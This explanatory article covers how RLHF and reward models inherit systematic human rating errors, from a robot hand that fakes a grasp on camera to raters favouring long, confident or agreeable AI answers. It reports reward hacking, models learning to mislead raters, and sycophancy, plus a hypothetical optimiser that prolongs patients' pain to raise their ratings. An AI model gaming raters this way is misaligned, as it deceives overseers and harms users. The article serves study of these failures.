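# Systematic bias in human ratings and how optimisation exploits it

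## What is valued, what raters score and what a reward model learns

Developers often cannot specify exactly what they want an AI system to do, but people can usually say which of two attempts looks better. Many AI systems, including the language models behind chat assistants, therefore learn from human ratings. These ratings contain systematic errors, and training that optimises strongly for high ratings tends to find outputs that people rate too highly. This is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. It is also a case of an older problem that economists call Goodhart's law, in which a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target.

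OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example from joint work with DeepMind's safety team. The researchers showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip came closer to the goal. An algorithm turned the answers into a reward, and the robot's control program trained on that reward. About 900 judgements, which took less than an hour of one person's time, produced a more elegant backflip than a reward function the researchers had spent two hours writing by hand.

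The robot did worse at grasping an object. It put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute the failure to raters seeing only a flat image of a three-dimensional scene, in which a hand in front of the object looks the same as a hand around it. The researchers who trained the robot added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

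The learning algorithm correctly predicted that raters would approve of clips in which the hand covered the object, and training produced more such clips. Ten times as many ratings from the same camera angle would have led to the same result. The white lines helped because they changed how raters judged the clips.

### Three quantities and two errors

Much of the confusion about learning from human feedback comes from conflating three quantities. The true value, V, is how good an outcome or answer is by the standard the designers intend. The human rating, H, is the score or preference that raters give with limited time, knowledge and attention. The learned reward, R, is the score from a reward model, which developers train to predict human ratings.

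*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) makes the same three-way distinction under other names. All three can be measured in one of its tasks, writing short programs.

| | Robot hand | Programming task |
|---|---|---|
| True value V | Whether the hand holds the object | Whether the program passes every test in a full set, 34 on average |
| Human rating H | Which clip people prefer on video | Whether a student with ten minutes to check it judges the program correct |
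| Learned reward R | A neural network's prediction of those preferences | Whether the program passes the two simplest tests |

The R in the programming column is a hand-built substitute for a trained reward model. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train one, so they watched their raters work, found that the raters mostly wrote two or three easy tests, and built R to do the same. R's verdicts correlated with the human ones at 0.59, almost as closely as two humans' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with the human verdicts at only 0.49.

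The gap between what training rewards and what the designers want splits into two parts:

R − V = (R − H) + (H − V)

R − H is model error, the amount by which the reward model mispredicts people's ratings. H − V is rater error, the amount by which people misjudge what they are rating. In the robot hand example, rater error was large and there was little or no model error.

Collecting more ratings reduces random error but not systematic error. Suppose that an answer deserves 5 points, that raters as a group overrate answers of its kind by 2, and that individual ratings scatter around the group's average with a standard deviation of 3. A single rating could easily be 3 points away from the group's average of 7, but the average of 900 ratings has a standard error of 0.1, so it will be close to 7. The scatter is random error, which varies without pattern from rating to rating and averages out.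 The 2 extra points are systematic error, which stays in the average because raters share it and it depends on features of the thing they rate. Where a formula needs a single number, H stands for the average over the whole pool of raters, so H − V is the systematic error alone.

Agreement among raters is a poor guide to systematic error. Casper and colleagues cite three projects in which annotators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, 63% to 77% of the time. Such figures reflect random error and differences of taste, but they can miss an error that every rater makes, as could have happened with the robot hand.

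### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) grew out of the 2017 work. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) set out its standard form for language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a model they have already trained to imitate good answers written by people. This model is a policy, a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The starting policy's probability of giving answer y to prompt x is π₀(y | x).

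Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. In PRISM, a public collection of such judgements, one user asked who the president of South Africa is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the user preferred that reply. Comparing answers is far easier than writing an ideal one, but it doesn't show precisely how much better the preferred answer is. It can also be very quick. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues behind OpenAI's 2017 account, describes robotics and video-game experiments in which contractors compared clips lasting one to two seconds and took three to five seconds per comparison on average.

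To turn choices into scores, RLHF relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of one answer beating another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(y beats y′) = σ(H(x, y) − H(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a lead of two points 88%, and a lead of three 95%. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change these probabilities. Rater error therefore does harm only when it inflates some answers to a prompt more than others.

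The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. They adjust its parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means maximising the average of

log σ(R(x, winner) − R(x, loser))

over all comparisons. If 80% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the best fit places the wrong answer about 1.4 points above the right one, because σ(1.4) is roughly 0.8. On that pair the model error is then zero.

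In the classical theory of paired comparisons, which Liu and colleagues review, the error of such a fit shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times the data halves it. The fitted scores converge on H, the scores that generated the choices. But these results apply to a fixed list of items, while a reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated. Casper and colleagues point out that many different reward functions can fit the same comparisons, even with unlimited data. Extra ratings reduce model error most dependably for answers that resemble the rated ones.

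Researchers usually model human error as random. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, whatever the clips contain. Other researchers multiply the score difference by a reliability coefficient for each rater, so that a less reliable rater follows the same ranking with more noise. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), standard practice still treats disagreement between raters as noise around one fixed preference function. These adjustments would not have helped with the robot hand, because the raters there consistently preferred the wrong clip.

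In the last step, developers train the policy to produce answers that score well under R without moving too far from where it started. For each prompt, the new policy π should maximise

(average of R(x, y) over answers y drawn from π) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term contains the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far the optimised policy has moved from the starting one:

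KL(π ‖ π₀) = sum over all answers y of π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

It is zero when the two policies are identical. For a policy that gives only the top 1% of the starting policy's answers, in the same relative proportions as before, it is log 100, or about 4.6. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is least reliable on text unlike its training data. Casper and colleagues note that without the penalty, language models trained this way often learn to output nonsense.

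The problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(βR(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its learned reward. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its odds against the other rise 2.7-fold at β = 1 and 148-fold at β = 5. Practical training algorithms only approximate this solution. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, fits the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the same formula and learns from the same choices, so raters' errors also affect policies trained this way.

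Here, β always means optimisation pressure, or how strongly training selects for a high proxy score. A proxy is any measurable stand-in (H or R) that developers optimise in place of V. A larger β means a weaker penalty and a policy further from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use β the same way in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Many other authors use β for the strength of the KL penalty, which is the inverse. Liu and colleagues do so when they discuss direct preference optimisation, but elsewhere in their survey they use τ for the penalty and β for the reliability of a rater. Gans (2026) uses λ for the penalty in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, so a small λ there corresponds to a large β here.

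### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which needs no further training. The system draws n answers from the starting policy, scores each with R and returns the highest-scoring one. Gans treats this as the alternative to RLHF when the model is used, because the developer can either train the policy in advance to favour high-scoring answers or leave it unchanged and select among its answers afterwards.

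The number n plays the role of β. With n = 1 there is no selection, and with n = 100 the chosen answer is, on average, at about the 99th percentile of the starting policy's answers by learned reward. If no two answers tie, best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u (written as a fraction between 0 and 1) by n·u^(n−1), and its KL divergence from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. That is about 0.6 for n = 4 and 3.6 for n = 100. Researchers can therefore compare how much true value best-of-n and RLHF each deliver at the same KL divergence.

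### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. In the popular version, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation destroying the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. It distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

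- Regressional: picking the highest proxy score also picks out the luck in that score. The student with the top exam mark is probably able, and probably also had a good day.
- Extremal: very high proxy values lie outside the range in which anyone observed the relationship. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: someone raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. A teacher who alters the marks in the grade book improves the grades and teaches nobody anything.
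- Adversarial: other people with aims of their own exploit the proxy. In a story from colonial India, possibly apocryphal, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and some residents began to breed them.

Random error alone is enough to produce regressional effects, so they affect every inexact measure. The other three kinds can arise even if the ratings contain no noise. The robot hand comes closest to the causal kind, because its movement changed the picture but not the grip. The problem arose from the training process and the camera angle, without an adversary.

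### The claim under examination

In item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". H therefore differs from V in a pattern that a model can learn. A system that learns faithfully from the raters' feedback acquires "an unfaithful description of human preferences", because the best predictor of human answers also predicts the mistakes in them. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI that managed to "perfectly learn and perfectly maximize" what its human operators reward would kill them.

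## Predictable errors when people judge outcomes

Item 20 gives no examples of the regular errors Yudkowsky has in mind. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a published dialogue about the item, opens with a request for examples. The first one given in reply is that the happiness people report during an activity doesn't match well with what they remember afterwards or predicted beforehand. Psychologists and economists had been studying such mismatches for decades, in experiments unrelated to AI.

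### Experienced, remembered and decision utility

Economists use the word "utility" for how good an outcome is for someone. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) separate several meanings of the word. Experienced utility is how good or bad something feels while it is happening, which is roughly what Jeremy Bentham meant by the word in 1789. Remembered utility is the person's overall verdict afterwards. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in choices, and economists infer it from what people pick or what they would pay.

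The three can differ. In the paper's example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

People with normal memories avoid the bad toaster, but they too can learn only from what they remember. A rating collected after an event measures remembered utility, and a choice between two options measures decision utility. If the true value V is how people feel during the event, both measurements can differ from V.

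### Peaks, endings and duration

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to hold a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30, during which the experimenter let the water warm to about 15 °C without telling the student. Most students found the extra 30 seconds less painful but still unpleasant. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. The long trial was chosen by 22 of the 32, and by 24 of 37 in a second run of the experiment, even though choosing the short one would have minimised their pain.

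Most of the students knew the long trial had lasted longer. On average, they still said it had caused less discomfort overall, which was false.

The researchers explain this with what psychologists now call the peak-end rule. People remember an episode as being close to the average of its most intense moment and its last moment, and its length hardly affects the memory (duration neglect). The two trials had equally bad worst moments, but the long one ended better. The rule also predicts that students who felt no improvement at the end should not prefer the long trial. Discomfort fell clearly during the extra 30 seconds for 21 students, and 17 of them chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no improvement, and only five of them chose it. The error is systematic because its direction depends on how the experience unfolds, with a milder ending making people remember the experience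 as better than it was.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tried this on 682 hospital patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. For a random half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. These patients had less pain in the final minutes than the others (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and about the same before that. Afterwards they rated the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9 out of 10).

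The trial supports duration neglect more clearly than it supports the peak-end rule. The length of the procedure correlated only weakly with patients' ratings (0.10), but their average pain predicted the ratings better (0.56) than their worst pain (0.44) or their pain at the end (0.33). Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, found a similar pattern when they pooled 174 results from this literature. Peaks and ends correlated with later judgements at 0.58, about as strongly as the average did, and duration had essentially no effect.

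The peak-end rule has limits. Do, Rupert and Wolford reported in 2008 that people were less happy with a good gift followed by a lesser one than with the good gift alone. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) reports three failed attempts to reproduce this, with 988 people aged 2 to 97. Endings also seem to matter little when people judge a whole day, according to research summarised in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*.

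Ratings also depend on when people give them. In *First impressions or good endings?*, Sinclair, Wang and Adcock (2024) had people open boxes of objects with the same total value. Soon afterwards, people preferred the boxes in which the best objects had come first. After a night's delay, they liked a cluster of good objects equally well wherever it came. To predict the error, we therefore need to know when the person rated the experience, as well as what it was like.

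Ariely and Loewenstein (2000) argue in *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?* that duration neglect is often a sensible response to the question people are asked. If a colleague asks how your trip to the Grand Canyon was, you describe how good it was, and you don't call two weeks of fairly pleasant days "wonderful" just because the trip was long. The colleague can decide separately how long to stay. In their experiments, people listened to annoying sounds lasting 10 to 22.5 seconds. The standardised regression coefficient for duration was 0.12 when people rated each sound by itself, 0.30 when they chose between a sound and a fixed alternative, and 0.33 when they named a price for hearing it again.

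This is a good reply to the charge that raters are irrational, but a rating that leaves out duration is still wrong as a measure of total pleasure or pain.

### What an optimiser would do with such ratings

Suppose a computer program controls how a painful ten-minute procedure ends, and its reward is the patient's rating afterwards. Pain is 4 out of 10 for the first nine minutes and 8 in the last. The program can stop at once, which ends the pain. It can withdraw the instrument slowly, so the pain falls by one point a minute to zero. Or it can give an anaesthetic that keeps the pain from rising above 6, and then stop at once. Total pain is the sum of the scores for each minute, and remembered pain follows the peak-end rule exactly.

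| | Total pain | Remembered pain | Average pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 44 | 8 | 4.4 |
| Withdraw slowly | 72 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Anaesthetic, then stop | 42 | 6 | 4.2 |

The anaesthetic causes the least pain, but the program withdraws slowly instead because that halves the remembered pain, even though it adds 28 points of real pain. If it can combine the two, it gives the anaesthetic and then withdraws slowly. Remembered pain falls to 3, but total pain is 57, more than if it had simply stopped.

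The result doesn't depend on the peak-end rule being exactly right. If patients remembered their average pain instead, slow withdrawal would still get the best rating, because the extra minutes of mild pain lower the average while adding to the total. The program could also find slow withdrawal without a theory of memory, by trying different endings and keeping the ones that patients rate well.

Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, asks whether doctors may deliberately prolong a procedure to improve how patients remember it. The main argument in favour is that patients with better memories of a procedure may be more willing to come back for cancer screening. Consent is a problem, because telling patients why the procedure is taking longer might destroy the effect, and patients who don't know about the extra minutes can't refuse them. The evidence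 for the benefit is also weak. In the colonoscopy trial, 53% of patients who had the longer procedure later had another colonoscopy, against 48% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. It became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for patients' medical history, the reason for the procedure and its findings.

### Forecasts of happiness

The best-known error in affective forecasting, which is predicting how future events will make us feel, is to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect happiness. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after a decision on tenure (a permanent post), and compared their answers with reports from people who had already received their decision. On a seven-point scale, the forecasters expected to be about two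 and a half points happier in the first five years if they got tenure than if they were denied it. Among people who were actually in those years, the gap was about half a point.

Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, name two causes of error in judging outcomes. People underestimate how far they will adapt to new circumstances, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about at the moment. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people judge a lasting state by the transition into it. Someone asked about life with paraplegia imagines becoming paralysed and gives little thought to daily life ten years later. The direction of the error is therefore predictable for changes that people adapt to, with forecasts too gloomy when the change is bad and too rosy when it is good.

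Researchers have found many times that people mispredict their feelings, but they dispute the size of the error. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that many studies asked mismatched questions. Participants first predicted how they would feel about an event and later reported how they felt in general, when the event was no longer on their minds. Matching the questions made forecasts look much more accurate. Researchers have a similar dispute about illness and disability. Patients often rate their lives more highly than healthy people expect, which could mean that healthy people forecast badly or that the two groups use the rating scale differently.

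### Insensitivity to scope

In *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1993) asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group read that this would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. A hundredfold increase in the number of birds saved raised the average answer by a tenth.

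Kahneman later explained this in much the same way as duration neglect. People picture one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and that image determines the amount. They neglect the number of birds, as they neglect the number of minutes in a painful procedure. The error is systematic because it depends on quantity. If raters value small numbers about right, they undervalue large ones, and the shortfall grows with the number.

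This happens partly because each group saw only one number. Ariely and Loewenstein describe an experiment by Christopher Hsee in which people set salaries for job candidates. One candidate had better university grades and the other had more experience in a programming language. People who saw both offered more to the experienced candidate, but people who saw only one offered more if it was the one with better grades, presumably because they didn't know how much programming experience was a lot.

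The bird survey is an extreme case. It also described the three numbers as shares of the bird population, all about 2% or less, so respondents had some reason to regard all three as small. The economist Richard Carson reviewed the field in 1997 and found that most surveys that tested whether payments rose with the size of the benefit found that they did. Payments often rise much less than proportionally, but that isn't always an error, because a household with a fixed budget can't pay a hundred times as much, and someone may reasonably care more about the first 2,000 birds than about the last.

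### Framing

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one version, the first programme would save 200 people, and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most students (72%) chose the first. In the other version, 400 people would die under the first programme, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this version, 78% chose the second.

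The two versions describe the same programmes but use different reference points, so the same outcome looks like a gain compared with 600 deaths or a loss compared with none. People tend to avoid risk when they think about gains and accept it when they think about losses. Whoever writes the description can therefore predict which way the wording will push the answers.

This finding has replicated well. In the first *Many Labs* project, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the disease problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found a clear effect, about half as large as the original. Researchers disagree about what it means. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two versions aren't quite equivalent and the change in preference is less of a mistake.

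### Answers that look good

Social desirability bias differs from the errors above because raters report what they think will make a good impression instead of what they really think. *What the Polls Don't Show* (Hadaway, Marler and Chaves, 1993) compared a telephone survey about churchgoing in one Ohio county with estimates of actual attendance at its churches. About 36% of Protestants said they had attended in the past week, but the estimate was about 20%.

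Some of these people may have been describing their usual habits, or the kind of person they think they are, without meaning to deceive anybody. Either way, the error predictably leans towards what the respondent's community approves of. *Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (Tourangeau and Yan, 2007) reviews evidence that people report embarrassing behaviour more often when they fill in a form themselves than when an interviewer asks. Privacy reduces the bias, which would be hard to explain if faulty memory were the only cause.

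This bias can make a rating differ from the rater's own judgement. A rater can see that an outcome is bad and still give it a high score, because a low one would seem unkind or ignorant. The human rating H includes this error as well as any errors of judgement. Ratings of AI answers have their own biases, discussed next.

### What makes a rating wrong

A rating can only be wrong by some standard. Reports of churchgoing can be checked against what happened, and forecasts of happiness against the happiness that follows. For framing, the standard is consistency. If two descriptions mean the same thing, a person who prefers a different programme under each has made a mistake somewhere, but consistency doesn't show which preference is mistaken. Nor can it settle the cold-water case without a view about what makes one episode better than another.

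One answer is the experience itself. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues derive a measure of it from three assumptions. Adding a neutral period to an episode leaves its value unchanged. Improving any moment never makes the whole worse. Replacing one part with a better part makes the whole better. If u(t) is how the person feels at time t, with zero as neutral, it follows that episodes rank according to

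total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where v is a function that never decreases and gives zero for a neutral moment. Duration counts fully, and the order of the moments doesn't matter. By this standard the students who chose the long trial were wrong. The paper limits the claim to cases in which somebody has already decided that experience is what matters, and it doesn't say that pleasure and pain are all that people should care about.

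Ariely and Loewenstein object that a person may care about how an episode develops. Suppose someone scores a painful episode by adding up the pain levels and then adding the last change in level, so that a lower score is better. Pain levels of 2, 5 and 8 score 15 + 3 = 18. A further period at level 4 brings the score down to 19 − 4 = 15, so the longer episode is better for this person, who counts all the pain but also dislikes pain that gets worse. Memories and anticipation are experiences too, so a longer colonoscopy with a gentler end could be better for a patient who would otherwise dread the next one for years.

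A second standard is informed preference, or what people would choose if they knew the relevant facts. It gives two answers in the cold-water case. When Kahneman and Carol Varey showed people hypothetical records of a short and a long episode side by side, almost all preferred the short one, but people who had been through both usually preferred the long one. In the cold-water paper, Kahneman and colleagues note that we normally consider personal experience better information than a description, but leave open which preference should count when a doctor asks for consent.

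The third standard, reflective endorsement, is whether people stand by a judgement once they understand how they reached it. Ariely and Loewenstein use it to separate mistakes from values. Most people want to change their answer when they learn that it breaks a basic rule of consistent choice, but people who prefer an improving sequence usually keep that preference after learning that the total is no higher. By this standard, a liking for good endings can be part of V. But the standard is slow to apply, and people's considered answers may depend on who explains the issue to them.

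Under this standard, the same choice can also be an error for one person but not for another. One student in the cold-water experiment compared the lengths of the two trials after choosing and muttered that the choice "doesn't seem to make much sense". The preference looks like an error for that student, but it need not be one for someone who makes the same comparison and still wants the gentler ending.

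## What raters of AI answers reward besides quality

Since 2023, researchers have measured what people favour in AI answers besides correctness and usefulness. This is difficult because style and quality often go together. Long answers tend to contain more information, so a high win rate for long answers doesn't prove that raters like length itself. Some researchers adjust for such differences statistically. Others deliberately vary the style, or check the facts themselves and compare their findings with the raters' judgements.

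### Length and formatting

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed AI models and vote for the better answer. Its leaderboard applies the Bradley-Terry model to the votes, giving each AI model a strength score. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group behind the site tried to separate style from substance by adding a term to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ · style difference)

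The style difference for length is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length, then normalised. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore count as about equal in length, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different. The fitted γ for length was 0.249, so if two answers are otherwise evenly matched, being longer by one unit on the normalised scale raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%.

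Formatting mattered much less than length. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, which suggests that answers with lists did well mostly because they were longer. Adjusting for both length and formatting dropped GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

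*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and emotional tone to the adjustment. Length still had by far the largest coefficient (0.238), and emoji made almost no difference. Before adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of contests, but tone had a small effect in the adjusted formula.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes similar votes from users of the company's own chat application, 89% of whom had a college degree. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing answer won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67% (some comparisons were ties). These figures don't control for quality either.

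Even the adjusted figures could mislead, because answers did not vary in length at random. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and may also make it better. Adjusting for length would then remove some of the effect of quality on the scores. The effect of style also varies with the task. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site's operators noticed in August 2025 that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, so they ranked those models without the adjustment while they investigated.

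### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied tone directly. They asked several language models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to write either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

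| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Repetition: crowdworkers | Repetition: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% | 10.5% |

The authoritative answers contained the most factual errors, yet crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. The same happened with repetition, which a reader can notice without looking anything up. This suggests that a confident tone leads raters to overlook even flaws that are easy to spot.

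The researchers' own count is essential because the instructions changed more than the tone. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. The count covers only about 60 answers per style, and the researchers acknowledge that they weren't strictly unbiased judges. But the gap between the two counts is large for authoritative answers, at 22 percentage points, compared with 5 for cautious ones.

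Crowdworkers also gave assertive answers higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality. This correlation is harder to interpret because good answers may sound more assertive.

### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether raters favour answers that agree with the user, using 15,000 comparisons that crowdworkers had made for the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's stated views. A statistical model estimated how much each feature mattered to the raters' choices with the others held fixed. It correctly predicted the preferred answer in 71% of new comparisons, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

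Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance.

An answer should agree with a user who is right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated users' valid claims from invalid ones. An AI grader scored how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claim and judged whether the claim deserved endorsement. Its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the majority verdict of human judges on 92% of 299 test items. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

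| User's claim | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore harmless. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where people strongly favoured answers that endorsed invalid moral claims. Arena voters judge replies to their own messages, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers pretended to be the user. Community Alignment collected judgements from people in five countries to study differences in values. People may be more forgiving of flattery when they are the ones being flattered, but the three collections also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so this comparison can't show whether that explains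 the Arena result. The margins are also unadjusted, so an agreeable answer may have won for some other reason.

### Errors that raters miss

Raters miss many errors even in answers with an ordinary tone. In answers generated without any instruction about style, Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in 20.3%, while crowdworkers found them in 4.3%. Crowdworkers also missed most misrepresentations of the user's request, finding them in 5.0% of answers compared with the researchers' 15.2%, even though they could see the request.

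Crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they had a reason to hurry because they were paid by the piece. They earned £0.60 for checking two answers for seven kinds of error. Median pay came to more than £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

Errors that raters do find may still have little effect on the overall score. In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues compared one group's overall ratings with another group's lists of errors. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less.

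Sharma and colleagues tested what happens when raters can't look anything up. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who believed it. One reply explained why the user was wrong, and the other agreed persuasively. Five people judged each pair. They usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. The persuasive replies were unusually strong, because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts.

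The raters in this experiment weren't the users whose beliefs the reply endorsed. Difficulty in telling a good argument from a bad one explains their mistakes better than a liking for sycophancy does, though the experiment is usually cited as evidence that people like sycophancy. The programming students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues faced a similar problem when they had ten minutes to judge a program.

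### Similar biases in reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. Because they tested software, they could control the answers more tightly than is usual in studies of people.

Researchers tested for length bias by comparing reward model scores for short and long correct solutions to the same school mathematics problems. The short solutions averaged 171 words and the long ones 477. An older reward model gave the long solutions higher scores. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a bias towards length, gave them lower scores and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

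To test the effect of confidence, the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to otherwise identical answers. All five models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged one. When the correct answer was the hedged one, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

The test for agreement used only questions that a reward model got right when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it on 24% to 63% of questions.

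These figures combine the errors of raters with the errors of reward models, so they don't show how biased people are. For example, the raters studied above generally favoured longer answers, but several of the newer reward models penalise them.

### Three causes of rater error

Sometimes raters can't check the answer. A rater can miss a wrong date in confident prose even without liking the prose. This error is systematic because nearly all raters miss faults that take a long time to find. An answer with a hidden fault therefore scores higher than an equally bad answer with an obvious one.

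Raters may also like a feature for its own sake, such as praise or being told they were right in an argument. Whether this preference counts as an error depends on V. If designers want answers to be pleasant to read, a friendly tone adds some true value. The preference becomes an error when raters give the feature more weight than the designers would, for example by preferring a warm endorsement of a bad decision to useful criticism.

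In other cases, raters use a feature as a sign of quality. Someone who can write three detailed pages about a tax rule usually knows something about tax, and people who are unsure of their facts often hedge. Hu (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found a related pattern in AI judges, where length affected ratings through the amount of information in the answer. Scale AI's users also preferred answers that took longer to load, and the company suspects they associated the wait with careful work. The association has some basis, since versions of the Claude models that spent longer reasoning did better on the platform's harder questions.

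A rater who can't check the facts can reasonably treat detail as a sign of quality, as long as good answers are detailed more often than bad ones. Suppose half of all answers are right, and that 70% of the right ones are detailed but only 30% of the wrong ones. A detailed answer then has a 70% chance of being right, so the rater should favour it. Now suppose a model makes every answer detailed, whether or not it is right. Only half of the detailed answers are now right, but a rater who trusts detail as much as before will still think each has a 70% chance of being right.

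Raters' habit of treating detail as a sign of correctness worked because wrong answers used to lack detail, but it fails once detail is easy to produce. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that training favours surface features because adding them is easier than reasoning better. A developer could make answers load more slowly without improving them.

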